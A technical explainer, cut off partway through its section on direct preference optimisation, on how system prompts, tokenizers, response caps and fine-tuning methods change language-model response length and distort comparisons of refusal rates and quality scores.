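# Response length under system prompts and fine-tuning, and how it confounds comparisons of model behaviour

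## What response length is and how a model comes to stop

Response length is the amount of text a language model produces in one answer, counted in tokens, words or characters. A language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short string such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers change response length deliberately when they ask a model to be brief, and unintentionally when they alter its tone, safety rules or training data. Unintended changes can distort research on model behaviour. For example, if a model given new instructions refuses more requests and also writes shorter answers, some of the measured difference may come from length alone. A length shift is the change in the distribution of response lengths that follows a change to the prompt or to the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets.

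### Prompts, training, refusals and judges

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation. It influences the model in the same way as any other text in the context and does not change the weights, so the developer can replace or delete it at any time.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights. In its simplest form, imitation, the developer trains the model to make each token of a set of example answers more probable. The examples normally include the token that marks the end of an answer, so the model also learns where to stop. Training on preference pairs uses two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model assigns them rewards, and training makes the highly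 rewarded ones more likely. Any of these methods can update all the weights or only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small addition that leaves the original weights frozen. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter trains two thin matrices holding about 131,000 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in full training.

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines the request. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests where the evaluator decides the model complied. Evaluators rarely read thousands of answers themselves. Some use phrase matching, which labels an answer a refusal if it contains a listed phrase such as "I cannot". Others use a judge, which is a language model or classifier that labels or scores another model's answers for compliance or quality.

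### The probability of stopping

A chat model's vocabulary includes an end-of-turn token, which many papers call "end-of-sequence" or EOS. At every step, the network assigns a probability to each token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The answer ends when the software draws the end-of-turn token. Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, therefore define an answer's length as the number of the first step at which that token appears.

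Suppose the end-of-turn token had the same probability h at every step. The chance of an answer exactly n tokens long would be (1 − h)^(n−1) × h, and the mean length would be 1/h. Raising h from 0.25% to 0.35% would cut the mean from 400 tokens to about 286, a drop of more than a quarter, even though the change would be too small to notice at any single step.

In practice, the probability of stopping varies within an answer, depending on the structure of the text. Zheng and colleagues give the example of JSON, a data format in which a model almost never stops between an opening brace and the closing one. If h_t is the probability of stopping at step t, the chance that an answer runs past n tokens is the product (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_n), and the mean length is the sum of these chances over n = 0, 1, 2, …. The same fall in mean length can therefore come from a slight rise in h_t everywhere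 or from a large rise at a few natural stopping points, such as the end of the first paragraph, but the two changes produce quite different length distributions.

To test the shape of the length distribution, Zheng and colleagues generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chat conversations and fitted several standard curves to the lengths. The exponential curve, which a constant h implies, passed a goodness-of-fit test for only 10.7% of the prompts. A log-t curve, which allows for rare and very long answers, passed for 93.1%. The log-t curve has three parameters and the exponential has one, but this added flexibility doesn't fully explain the difference, since a two-parameter version of the log-t curve still passed for 90.6% and the Weibull curve, also with two parameters, passed for only 19.0%.

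Their explanation is that an answer can take many different paths, some of which have a very low stopping rate. Suppose, for example, that half of a model's answers have h = 1% and the other half have h = 0.1%. The average stopping probability starts at 0.55%. By token 400, nearly all of the answers with h = 1% have ended, so the average among those still running has dropped to about 0.12%, even though no answer's rate has changed. The mean length is 550 tokens and the median is 180.

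Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, found a related pattern in mathematics. They collected ten answers from each of ten model set-ups to 2,787 competition problems and estimated the rates at which unfinished answers end correctly and incorrectly. In all ten set-ups the rate of correct endings rose early and then fell, so an answer that had already run long was less likely to finish correctly at the next token. Letting the rates vary with length cut the prediction error on new questions by a modest 3.0% relative to a constant-rate model, while information about the question cut it by 6.4%.

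The probability of stopping depends on everything in the context, and the model's internal state carries information about length from the start. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations, to predict the length of an answer before the model had produced its first token. On ordinary-language tasks, the probe's error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the error from always guessing the median length. On one set of school mathematics problems, surface features of the prompt, such as its length and vocabulary, were enough to achieve about half of the probe's improvement over the median guess. They also trained a second probe to predict, at every position in an answer, how many tokens remained. Adding this second probe's direction to one layer's activations changed the mean answer length on the same mathematics problems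 from 227 tokens to 155 or 283, depending on the sign. They caution that the model may not use this direction when nobody alters its activations. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on training models to follow length instructions, found a similar signal mainly in the deeper layers.

These results make it plausible that an instruction or a change of weights can shift the probability of stopping throughout an answer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how a dishonest provider might inflate bills by lengthening answers. The methods tested, including a hidden system-prompt instruction and a LoRA adapter, sharply lowered the probability of the end-of-turn token at first, but a further intervention lowered it only marginally.

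Diffusion language models stop in a different way. They fill a whole block of positions at once and refine them over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes such a model answering a request for two sentences on photosynthesis. After the first pass, the model gave near-100% probability to empty padding at every position beyond 55, before the words were settled.

### Tokens, words and characters

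Tokens are the natural unit for the stopping process, and providers also use them for prices and limits. But token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which varies between models. In the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 (2026), Anthropic warned that the new tokenizer turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as its predecessor's did, depending on the type of content. Claude Fable 5 uses the same tokenizer, according to Anthropic's migration notes, and produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same content than models before Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the tokenizer as unchanged since Fable 5. The programmer Simon Willison compared Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 on a text-heavy 30-page PDF and got a ratio of only 1.08, well below what he had measured on raw text, so no single conversion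 factor works for all content.

A tokenizer change can reverse the result of a length comparison. If a new model writes 20% less text than the old one but its tokenizer yields 30% more tokens for the same text, an average of 1,000 tokens rises to 1,040. A finer tokenizer also lowers the stopping probability h at each step, because it spreads the same answer over more steps. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 also reasons at greater length at higher effort settings, so a raw token count mixes that real change with the change of tokenizer.

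Character counts don't depend on the tokenizer, so they are safer for comparing models from different developers, but they include formatting marks unless someone removes them. Word counts are easiest for a reader to picture but work poorly for code, formulas and languages written without spaces. Token counts work well for comparing responses from a single model, or from a model and its fine-tuned version if both use the same tokenizer.

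### Averages, spread and hidden reasoning

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary considerably in length by chance, and an average over one answer per prompt hides this variation. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, generated 16 answers to each prompt with two open models of seven to eight billion parameters. Across mathematics, coding, long-text and chat tasks, answer lengths typically deviated from the prompt's median by 11.5% to 18.2%. For six illustrative prompts, the longest answer was two to four times the median length. The length distributions for Zheng and colleagues' chat prompts had far heavier tails. The 99th percentile was on average almost 11 times the median, and the longest tenth of answers contained 35.7% of all the text. In such data, a few very long answers can change the mean without changing the median. Reporting the mean, the median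 and an upper percentile shows whether all answers grew or only the longest ones.

Many current models also produce reasoning before the visible answer. An evaluator may count the reasoning, the answer or both, and the choice can change the result. Outsiders often cannot count the reasoning in characters. Anthropic, for example, never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5 and offers only summaries.

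### Excess length and YapBench

Raw length is a poor measure of whether an answer is too long, because some questions need more text than others. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark that measures how far an answer exceeds the shortest sufficient one. It has 304 English prompts for which a short reply is enough: 60 are empty or ambiguous messages such as "42" or "help", 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. For each prompt the team wrote a minimal answer, such as "George Orwell" for the author of *1984*. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters in its answer beyond that minimum, or zero if there are none. The overall index is the unweighted average of the three groups' median scores.

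Borisov and colleagues queried the models without a system prompt and left formatting marks and hidden reasoning out of the character count. They ranked 76 entries, with some models entered twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The index ran from 22.7 excess characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. GPT-5.2 scored 86.8, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 539.8. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was weak (r = 0.21 over 57 models). A model's wordiness could also vary with the kind of prompt. GPT-5 exceeded the minimum by 8.5 characters on factual questions and by 272.5 on ambiguous messages. Turning reasoning on could shorten or lengthen the visible answer. It lowered the index for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 426 to 215 and raised it for Qwen-Plus from 267 to 800.

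The ranking covers models available at the end of 2025, but its method has two limits that also apply to newer models. The team did not check whether answers were correct, because they considered the questions trivial, so a wrong answer scores the same as a correct one of equal length. The minimal answer is also a matter of judgement, especially for ambiguous messages, where some users might want more than a request to rephrase.

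### Response caps

Evaluators usually set a response cap, a limit on the number of tokens a model may generate. An answer that would have run longer is cut off, and its recorded length is the cap rather than its true length. The share of answers cut off depends on the task. When Merzouk and colleagues used a cap of 1,024 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B, it cut off under 0.5% of answers on school mathematics, 14 to 16% on competition mathematics, and 31 to 37.5% on a set of problems that call for long reasoning.

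A cap shrinks differences between conditions, because it cuts more from the condition with longer answers. The constant-probability model from above shows by how much:

| Measure, in tokens | h = 0.25% | h = 0.35% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean without a cap | 400 | 286 |
| Mean with a cap of 512, cut-off answers counted as 512 | 289 | 238 |
| Mean with a cap of 512, cut-off answers dropped | 203 | 184 |
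| Median, with the cap or without | 277 | 198 |

A true gap of 114 tokens falls to about 51 when the evaluator counts cut-off answers as if they ended at the cap, and to about 20 when the evaluator discards them. The median doesn't change as long as fewer than half of the answers reach the cap. Jiang and colleagues keep cut-off answers in the data and treat them as right-censored, a term from survival statistics which means that the estimate uses only the fact that their true length exceeds the cap.

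A cap on response length can hide whether an answer would have been correct, as well as how long it would have been. Jiang and colleagues show three answers from Qwen3-8B to the same number-theory problem: one correct after 1,478 tokens, one wrong after 3,032, and one cut off mid-calculation at the 4,096-token cap. Accuracy calculated only on finished answers leaves out the third. A cap can also change refusal scores, because it limits how much of each answer is scored.

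Evaluators can record which answers the cap cut off. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that the company's programming interface attaches a code to each response, which distinguishes a natural ending from a cutoff at the cap and from a refusal by the company's safety classifiers. Checking this code matters with reasoning models. On Claude Fable 5.2, for example, hidden reasoning counts towards the cap, so a low limit can end a response before any visible text appears, and an evaluator who ignored the code would record a length of zero.

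## How a system prompt changes response length

Some system prompts state a length, such as "answer in under 100 words". Others imply one by asking for a tone or a role, because a formal adviser and a chatty friend write at different lengths. A third group covers other things, such as banned punctuation or the name of the company running the service. The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to how much it changes response length. In one experiment, a ban on commas shortened a model's answers by more than half.

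### The Claude Code length limit

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, in which a Claude model edits files and runs commands through tool calls. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt when it released the model on April 16, 2026. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". It also applied to the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

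According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic found no regression on the evaluations it ran during several weeks of internal testing before the release. While investigating user complaints, engineers then removed individual lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the line limiting response length lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. The complaints are weak evidence about the length limit's effect, because two other changes, a lower default for reasoning and a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, had affected users since March.

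Anthropic did not publish the change in response length, so outsiders can't tell how closely the models followed the limit. It also did not name the evaluation, give a margin of error or say whether the 3% was relative or in percentage points. A drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance, but that is less likely because it appeared in two models.

It is also unclear how much each limit contributed to the drop, because the published result covers both together. The 100-word limit on final responses may cut something the user needs, while the 25-word limit between tool calls may leave the model less room to work through a problem. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, which fits the second explanation.

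### Obedience to numeric limits

Models often miss an exact word count but usually come close. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked thirteen models to answer 100 short tasks in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, with three attempts at each. The main results exclude two Gemini models because of problems with their saved outputs. The other eleven, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off, hit the exact count in 49.5% of answers. The average error was 0.71 words across all answers, or about 1.4 words per miss. In a repeat test, 31.5% of answers were too short and 19.3% too long. When the instruction allowed anything from 8 to 12 words, six of the models complied 89.4% of the time.

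Compliance also depended on how the researchers phrased the limit. "Answer using exactly N words" worked far better than "Use no word count except N", which brought compliance down to 18.7%. Putting the number at the end of a positive instruction also lowered compliance, from 54.9% to 36.7% among nine models, so negative wording was only part of the problem. The phrasing also changed how the models ranked. Claude Opus 4.8 came first under the plain wording and fifth under "Use no word count except N", and 24.1% of the model pairs with a clear order swapped places. The results of an obedience test that uses a single phrasing therefore depend on that phrasing as well as on the model.

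These limits are much shorter than the 100-word limit in Claude Code, and Zhan and colleagues put them in the user's message, with no system prompt. An error of one or two words would hardly matter in a 100-word answer, but the study doesn't show whether errors grow as the target length increases.

Language models have difficulty following length instructions partly because they count poorly. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) proposes a prompt that makes the model write countdown markers as it goes, so the count is visible in the text. An evaluator who uses this method has to remove the markers before measuring length.

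A model may also overlook a length limit when a long system prompt contains many other rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The rules always included a word-count range, and most of the others required or banned particular words. With 80 rules, no essay from any model satisfied all of them. The models may still have followed the word-count rule, because even a model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would satisfy every rule in fewer than 2% of its essays.

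### Verbosity and effort settings

Some providers also let developers influence length through a setting sent alongside the prompt. OpenAI introduced a verbosity setting with GPT-5, which can be low, medium or high. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* calls it a way to "hint" at the desired length and advises developers to change the setting rather than the prompt. An OpenAI help page says that verbosity influences the level of detail but, unlike the response cap, sets no hard limit. There is no setting for a minimum length, so developers have to request one in the prompt.

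A verbosity setting lets researchers change response length while keeping the visible prompt the same in every condition, but outsiders can't see how the setting works. A provider could implement it by inserting a hidden instruction, and researchers would then be comparing two system prompts without knowing it.

Anthropic's closest equivalent is the effort setting, which mainly controls how much a model reasons. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" that applies to hidden reasoning, tool calls and visible text. On Claude Fable 5.2, effort barely changes reply length, and on Claude Opus 5, lowering it does not reliably shorten replies. For both models, Anthropic recommends setting length through the prompt. A researcher who lowers effort to get shorter answers may therefore reduce reasoning and possibly accuracy, while the visible text stays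 about as long.

The effect of a brevity instruction also depends on the model's default length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* recommended clear and concrete length constraints. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that broad instructions such as "Be concise" can make answers too brief, because GPT-5.6 is already more concise than GPT-5.5. It suggests using the verbosity setting for the general level of detail and the prompt for task-specific requirements, including what a short answer must contain. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as tending to give detailed, formatted responses but following instructions better than earlier models.

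These guides contain no measurements of answer length, but they suggest that a change in length depends on both the prompt and the model. If two models receive the same brevity instruction and one writes less, it may have followed the instruction more closely, or its answers may already be shorter without it. Running each model without the instruction would distinguish these explanations.

### Requests for a formal tone

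A prompt can shorten answers considerably without mentioning length. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) generated answers to 40 questions that call for several paragraphs, such as how vaccines work or how to start a small business. They did this with and without an added instruction, capping answers at 1,024 tokens. A judge then saw both answers side by side and rated how comprehensively each covered the topic, from 1 to 10.

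One instruction asked for a strictly professional and formal tone, without exclamation marks or casual language. The researchers tested it on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and word counts fell by 17% to 34%. Qwen lost 148 words per answer, far more than a few pleasantries would account for. Three other instructions of the kind that businesses use also lowered the ratings:

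| Instruction | Change in comprehensiveness, Llama | Change in comprehensiveness, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| No greeting or conversational opener | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Hedged claims ("may", "might") | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Plain language for a general audience | −33.1% | −50.1% |

The plain-language result is hard to interpret, as Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues acknowledge, because the instruction to use plain language is a request for simpler content, unlike the instruction to use a formal tone.

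The main experiment used eight bans on punctuation, lists or common words, which have even less to do with length. It tested seven instruction-tuned models, which are models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Average comprehensiveness, as judged by GPT-4o, fell by between 17.4% (Mistral-7B) and 48.1% (Qwen-2.5-7B). A ban on commas cut Llama-3.1-8B's average answer from 685 tokens to 297. Larger models did not always lose less comprehensiveness, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 lost 34.7% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 lost 25.9%.

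The researchers also tested base models, the versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral before instruction tuning. Their average ratings changed by −11% to +7% under the same bans. This suggests that the models learned during instruction tuning to write detailed answers in a particular format, and that they write much less when an instruction bans that format.

The evidence is a limited guide to system prompts today. The researchers added the bans to the end of the user's question, and a model may treat an instruction in a system prompt differently. They tested the formal tone on only two models, both from 2024, and none of the seven models is a current flagship.

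Shortening a system prompt can also change how much a model produces, but the available figures don't isolate response length. OpenAI reports that shorter system prompts reduced total tokens by 41% to 66% and raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% in some of its internal coding tests. Total tokens normally include the prompt, which an agent reads again at every step, so much of the saving may have come from the input.

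### The opening of the answer

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that a model's first one to three tokens determine whether its response takes a short or a long form. Llama typically opened an explanation of gradient descent with a bold title, but it began with an ordinary sentence under a ban.

To measure the change, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without each of two bans, on five questions. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Across three models, it averaged 0.46 to 0.54 over the first three tokens and 0.90 to nearly 1 over tokens 11 to 20.

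The early figures show that a ban changes how an answer begins. The later figures show little, because by then each run is continuing a different text. Two unconstrained answers to the same question would also diverge after a few words, and the researchers don't report a comparison between two such answers.

The instruction against conversational openers provides more direct evidence that the beginning of an answer affects its length. It banned phrases such as "Certainly!" and "Great question!", and Qwen's answers fell from 448 words to 113. The researchers conclude that the usual opening triggers the detailed format. However, the instruction also told the model to start directly with its first substantive sentence, which could have shortened the answers by implying that they should be brief.

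They also found that a linear probe could predict the length of an answer before the model generated the first token. The probe explained between 51% and 94% of the variance in length across five instruction-tuned models, and the models whose answers degraded most had the most predictable lengths. But the test mixed answers with and without bans, so a probe could do well just by detecting a ban. For example, if 40 unconstrained answers averaged 440 words and 80 constrained ones averaged 60, with a standard deviation of 60 words in each group, knowing only which group an answer belonged to would explain 90% of the variance. Merzouk and colleagues' probes are better evidence of early planning, because they predicted length without this contrast between instructions.

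In another test, the models first answered freely and then rewrote their answers to comply with the ban. The rewritten answers kept 96% of the original length for Llama, 91% for Mistral and 59% for Qwen. When the models wrote under the ban from the start, the figures were 49%, 52% and 13%. So Llama and Mistral could write long answers without commas. But the rewriting instruction also asked the models to stay comprehensive, and the same request might have lengthened the answers they wrote under the ban from the start.

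These tests make it likely that the prompt influences the form of an answer before the model starts writing, and that the opening words are the first visible sign of this. A researcher could test whether the opening itself determines the length by forcing a constrained model to begin with the opening it uses without the constraint, then checking whether the rest of the answer returns to its usual length.

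### Whether the judge rewarded length

Unlike the fall in word counts, the fall in comprehensiveness depends on a judge's scores, and judges can favour long answers. Asking a model to be verbose raises its score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares pairs of answers. The scoring guide in *One Token Away from Collapse* makes this problem worse by reserving the lowest scores, 1 to 3, for answers that are "very brief or shallow". The judge also rated usefulness, but those ratings tracked comprehensiveness almost perfectly, so they are of little help as a check.

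When GPT-4o-mini judged each answer alone, Llama's quality scores fell by an average of 3.5%, compared with a 23.4% drop in comprehensiveness when it judged the answers in pairs. The researchers take this as evidence that a judge misses lost content when it has nothing to compare an answer with. Seeing the answers side by side may instead make the difference in length more noticeable and exaggerate its importance. The two scores don't show which explanation is right.

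Human evaluators agreed with the paired judge on the direction of the effect. Ten evaluators with graduate-level training in science or engineering compared 960 pairs without knowing which answer came from which condition. Their comprehensiveness ratings fell by 17.4% for Mistral, 27.0% for Llama and 46.9% for Qwen. Ratings for information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings for style. The researchers present this as proof against a length bias, but someone who favours long answers would probably show it most when rating comprehensiveness. The evaluators also rated the shorter answers as less concise. Their instructions said that a short answer with little content is "empty, not concise", which explains part of this result, but a general preference for the fuller answer may have affected every rating.

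The most useful check counts factual claims instead of relying on ratings. For eight questions, GPT-4o listed the claims in each unconstrained answer and then looked for them in the constrained one. On average, the constrained answers kept 49.8% of the claims and were 49.0% as long. The researchers conclude that the constrained answers lost content as well as words.

That conclusion needs a baseline, because two unconstrained answers to the same question would not contain all the same claims either. The ban on lists offers a rough substitute, since it hardly shortened the answers of two models:

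| Model | Length kept, no commas | Claims kept, no commas | Length kept, no lists | Claims kept, no lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 55.0% | 92.5% | 59.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.2% | 49.9% | 105.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.5% | 33.9% | 69.0% | 55.6% |

Llama and Mistral kept only about 59% of the claims even when their answers stayed about the same length. If that is close to the normal overlap between two full answers, a ban on commas reduced Llama's coverage by only about four percentage points while halving the length of its answers. Qwen's coverage fell much more, by about 22 points. Shorter answers therefore did lose content, clearly for Qwen, but the headline figure of 49.8% probably overstates the loss.

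### API and web versions of the same product

Answers from the same product can also differ in length depending on how people use it. Developers' software sends requests to a model through an API, while most people use a website or an app. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to ChatGPT with GPT-5, once through each product's API and once through its website. They collected all the answers within one week in October 2025.

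Gemini's answers were longer through the API than on the website, averaging 2,333 characters compared with 1,746. ChatGPT's answers were almost twice as long on the website, averaging 2,752 characters compared with 1,389 through the API.

Companies often give their consumer apps system prompts that API users don't receive. Anthropic, for example, publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, as Willison noted in September 2026. Such a prompt could easily change the length of an answer by asking for a certain tone or format.

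But the two routes also differed in other ways. Lipphardt and colleagues told the model that it was an expert at responding to statements, using the system prompt in the API and the beginning of the user's message on the website. The website may also have used different defaults for reasoning and verbosity, a different version of the model or additional safety filters. A script saved the API answers, while the researchers copied the website's answers by hand, which can remove formatting marks from the character count. They state that they can't determine the cause from outside.

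All 100 questions were sensitive and there was no harmless comparison set, so some of the difference in length may come from how each version handles sensitive topics. For both products, human annotators and two language-model judges more often found the website's answer the more restricted of the two. The website's answers were longer for ChatGPT but shorter for Gemini, so greater caution alone does not explain the difference in length.

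If the system prompt for a product's web version is public, a researcher could send the same prompt through the API. Any remaining difference in length between the web and API responses would have to come from something other than the system prompt.

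## How fine-tuning changes response length

Shifts in response length from fine-tuning persist when the system prompt changes, and developers often cause them without choosing a target length. These shifts can come from how long the example answers are, which answer in a preference pair is longer, or how the training code averages over tokens.

### Imitation of example answers

In imitation training, the loss on an example is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token. An answer of n tokens, counting the end-of-turn token, has n − 1 positions at which the model learns to continue and one at which it learns to stop. If the stopping probability h were constant, the loss would be lowest when h equals one divided by the mean length of the examples. Training would therefore move h to 1% if the examples averaged 100 tokens, and to 0.25% if they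 averaged 400. A real model can learn a different stopping probability for each context, so it also learns which kinds of question get long answers.

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can make a model's answers much shorter. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3.8-27B on 519 Korean answers that a rule-based program had rewritten in a different style. After one pass through the data, the model's median answer length fell from about 1,480 characters to 152. An earlier run on 2,992 examples had barely changed the model, because the training answers were almost the same as what it already wrote.

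In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied the length of the training examples. They fine-tuned three base models on only the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base models on the 1,000 answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had rated best. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the models trained on the longest answers wrote 1.9 to 2.4 times as much as the comparison models. For Llama-2-7B, raising the response cap from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens increased the average length by a further 27%, so the lower cap had been cutting some answers off.

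However, longer training examples did not always produce longer answers. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on LIMA, a hand-picked set of 1,000 examples that are more than twice as long as the longest ones in Alpaca. Depending on the base model, the answers ranged from 25% shorter to 28% longer than those of the models trained on Alpaca's longest answers. Most of LIMA comes from community forums, so the models may have learned to write at length only for questions of that kind. Zhao and colleagues also tracked one model over several passes through its training data, and its answers became progressively shorter after an early stage.

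Fine-tuning on short answers does not always shorten a model's output. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) describes training Phi-3-mini on human-written answers for 100 passes, after which the model's answers were about 25% longer, relative to the human ones, than before. The paper suggests that the training was too small to override the model's existing behaviour or that it disturbed its stopping mechanism. Accidentally leaving the end-of-turn token out of the loss could also have this effect.

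Response length also depended on the training data in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026). Standard imitation training on long reasoning monologues produced a model that closely matched their length and tone. This model wrote the longest answers in the comparison but was much less accurate than models trained with other methods.

In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI used concise, correct data to train small models that answer questions about images. These models used about 30 tokens per answer, compared with 1,284 for Qwen3.5-4B, but Qwen3.5-4B differs from them in much more than its training data. DatologyAI's own four-billion-parameter model trained on the uncurated data is a fairer comparison. The published costs and accuracies imply that it wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the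 version trained on curated data.

Fine-tuning can also change how much response length varies. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) compares several versions of Llama-3.2-3B on short quiz questions. The original model averaged 7.1 tokens per answer, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Training a LoRA adapter cut the average to 4.7 and the standard deviation to 1.6. Placing a few short example answers in the prompt instead cut the average to 5.9 but left the standard deviation almost unchanged at 4.4.

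### Direct control of length during imitation

Training by imitation does not separately penalise a model for exceeding a requested length, since the end-of-turn token is only one of the tokens in each example. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) gives an example in which a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters exceeded the requested length in 253 long descriptions. In 232 of these, the text had met both the word limit and the requested number of sentences at the end of an earlier sentence, but the model kept writing. Software that stopped the model at such a point recovered much of the lost compliance, with slightly worse results on vocabulary and content.

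A developer can instead add a length term to the loss. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) tests this on clinical reasoning, weighting the term by λ. With ordinary imitation, answers averaged 256 tokens and accuracy was 40.8%. With λ = 0.25, they averaged about 70 tokens and accuracy was 44.0%. The whole distribution moved towards shorter answers, which suggests that the model had learned to stop earlier. Raising λ to 0.50 shortened answers by only about four more tokens, but accuracy fell to 31.9%. At λ = 1.00 it was 4.6%, a collapse that would have been hard to predict from length alone.

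### Prompt loss weight

Developers often compute the imitation loss on the answer alone. A prompt loss weight, w, also trains the model to predict the tokens of the prompt:

loss = −Σ log p(answer tokens) − w × Σ log p(prompt tokens)

With a prompt loss weight (w) of 0, the model learns only to write the answer. With w = 1, each prompt token counts as much as an answer token in the training loss. OpenAI's fine-tuning service let users set w until January 2024, with a default of 0.01.

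*Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) tested ten weights on three datasets and two seven-billion-parameter Llama models. In one dataset, the answers averaged only 15 tokens and the prompts about 179. Models trained on this dataset generally wrote longer answers to AlpacaEval prompts as the weight increased. Their scores on two benchmarks that require long answers rose by around 20 percentage points, with the best results near w = 1. On multiple-choice and short-answer tests, the gain was below two points, and on several of these tests the best weight was well below 1. For the two datasets with long answers, performance was not significantly related to the weight.

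The researchers attribute the longer answers to less overfitting, since the models memorised most of the short training answers at low weights and fewer at higher weights. But the way they built the short dataset suggests a more specific cause. Where an original answer was longer than its prompt, they moved it into the prompt and asked the model to guess the instruction that had produced it. A high weight therefore trained the model to write the original long answers. Two further short datasets gave similar benchmark results, but the researchers had built them the same way. Short-answer data with ordinary prompts, such as exam questions, might not lengthen a model's answers as much.

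### Preference pairs and reward models

Preference pairs can affect response length even when nobody asks the people comparing the answers to consider it. One common method trains a reward model on the pairs to predict which answers people prefer, then uses its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this method with Llama-7B and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then the standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step. They used the datasets WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (dialogue).

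To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also replaced the reward model with a rule based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers at a target number of tokens. Other language models, simulating human annotators, then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model.

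| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens before and after standard PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers, and training with a rule that rewarded only length worked about as well as training with the reward model. The simulated annotators may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. The model trained on the length rule won 56% of its comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% with an average of 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving too far from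 the starting model discouraged padding and led to more descriptive text.

They also tried several changes to PPO, including a direct length penalty. Many of these reduced the growth in length, but none of the successful runs brought answers back to their original length. They traced most of the problem to the reward models, whose scores were strongly correlated with length.

### Direct preference optimisation

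Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training with a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. The implicit reward of an answer y to a prompt x is a sum over tokens:

r(x, y) = β × Σ_t log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

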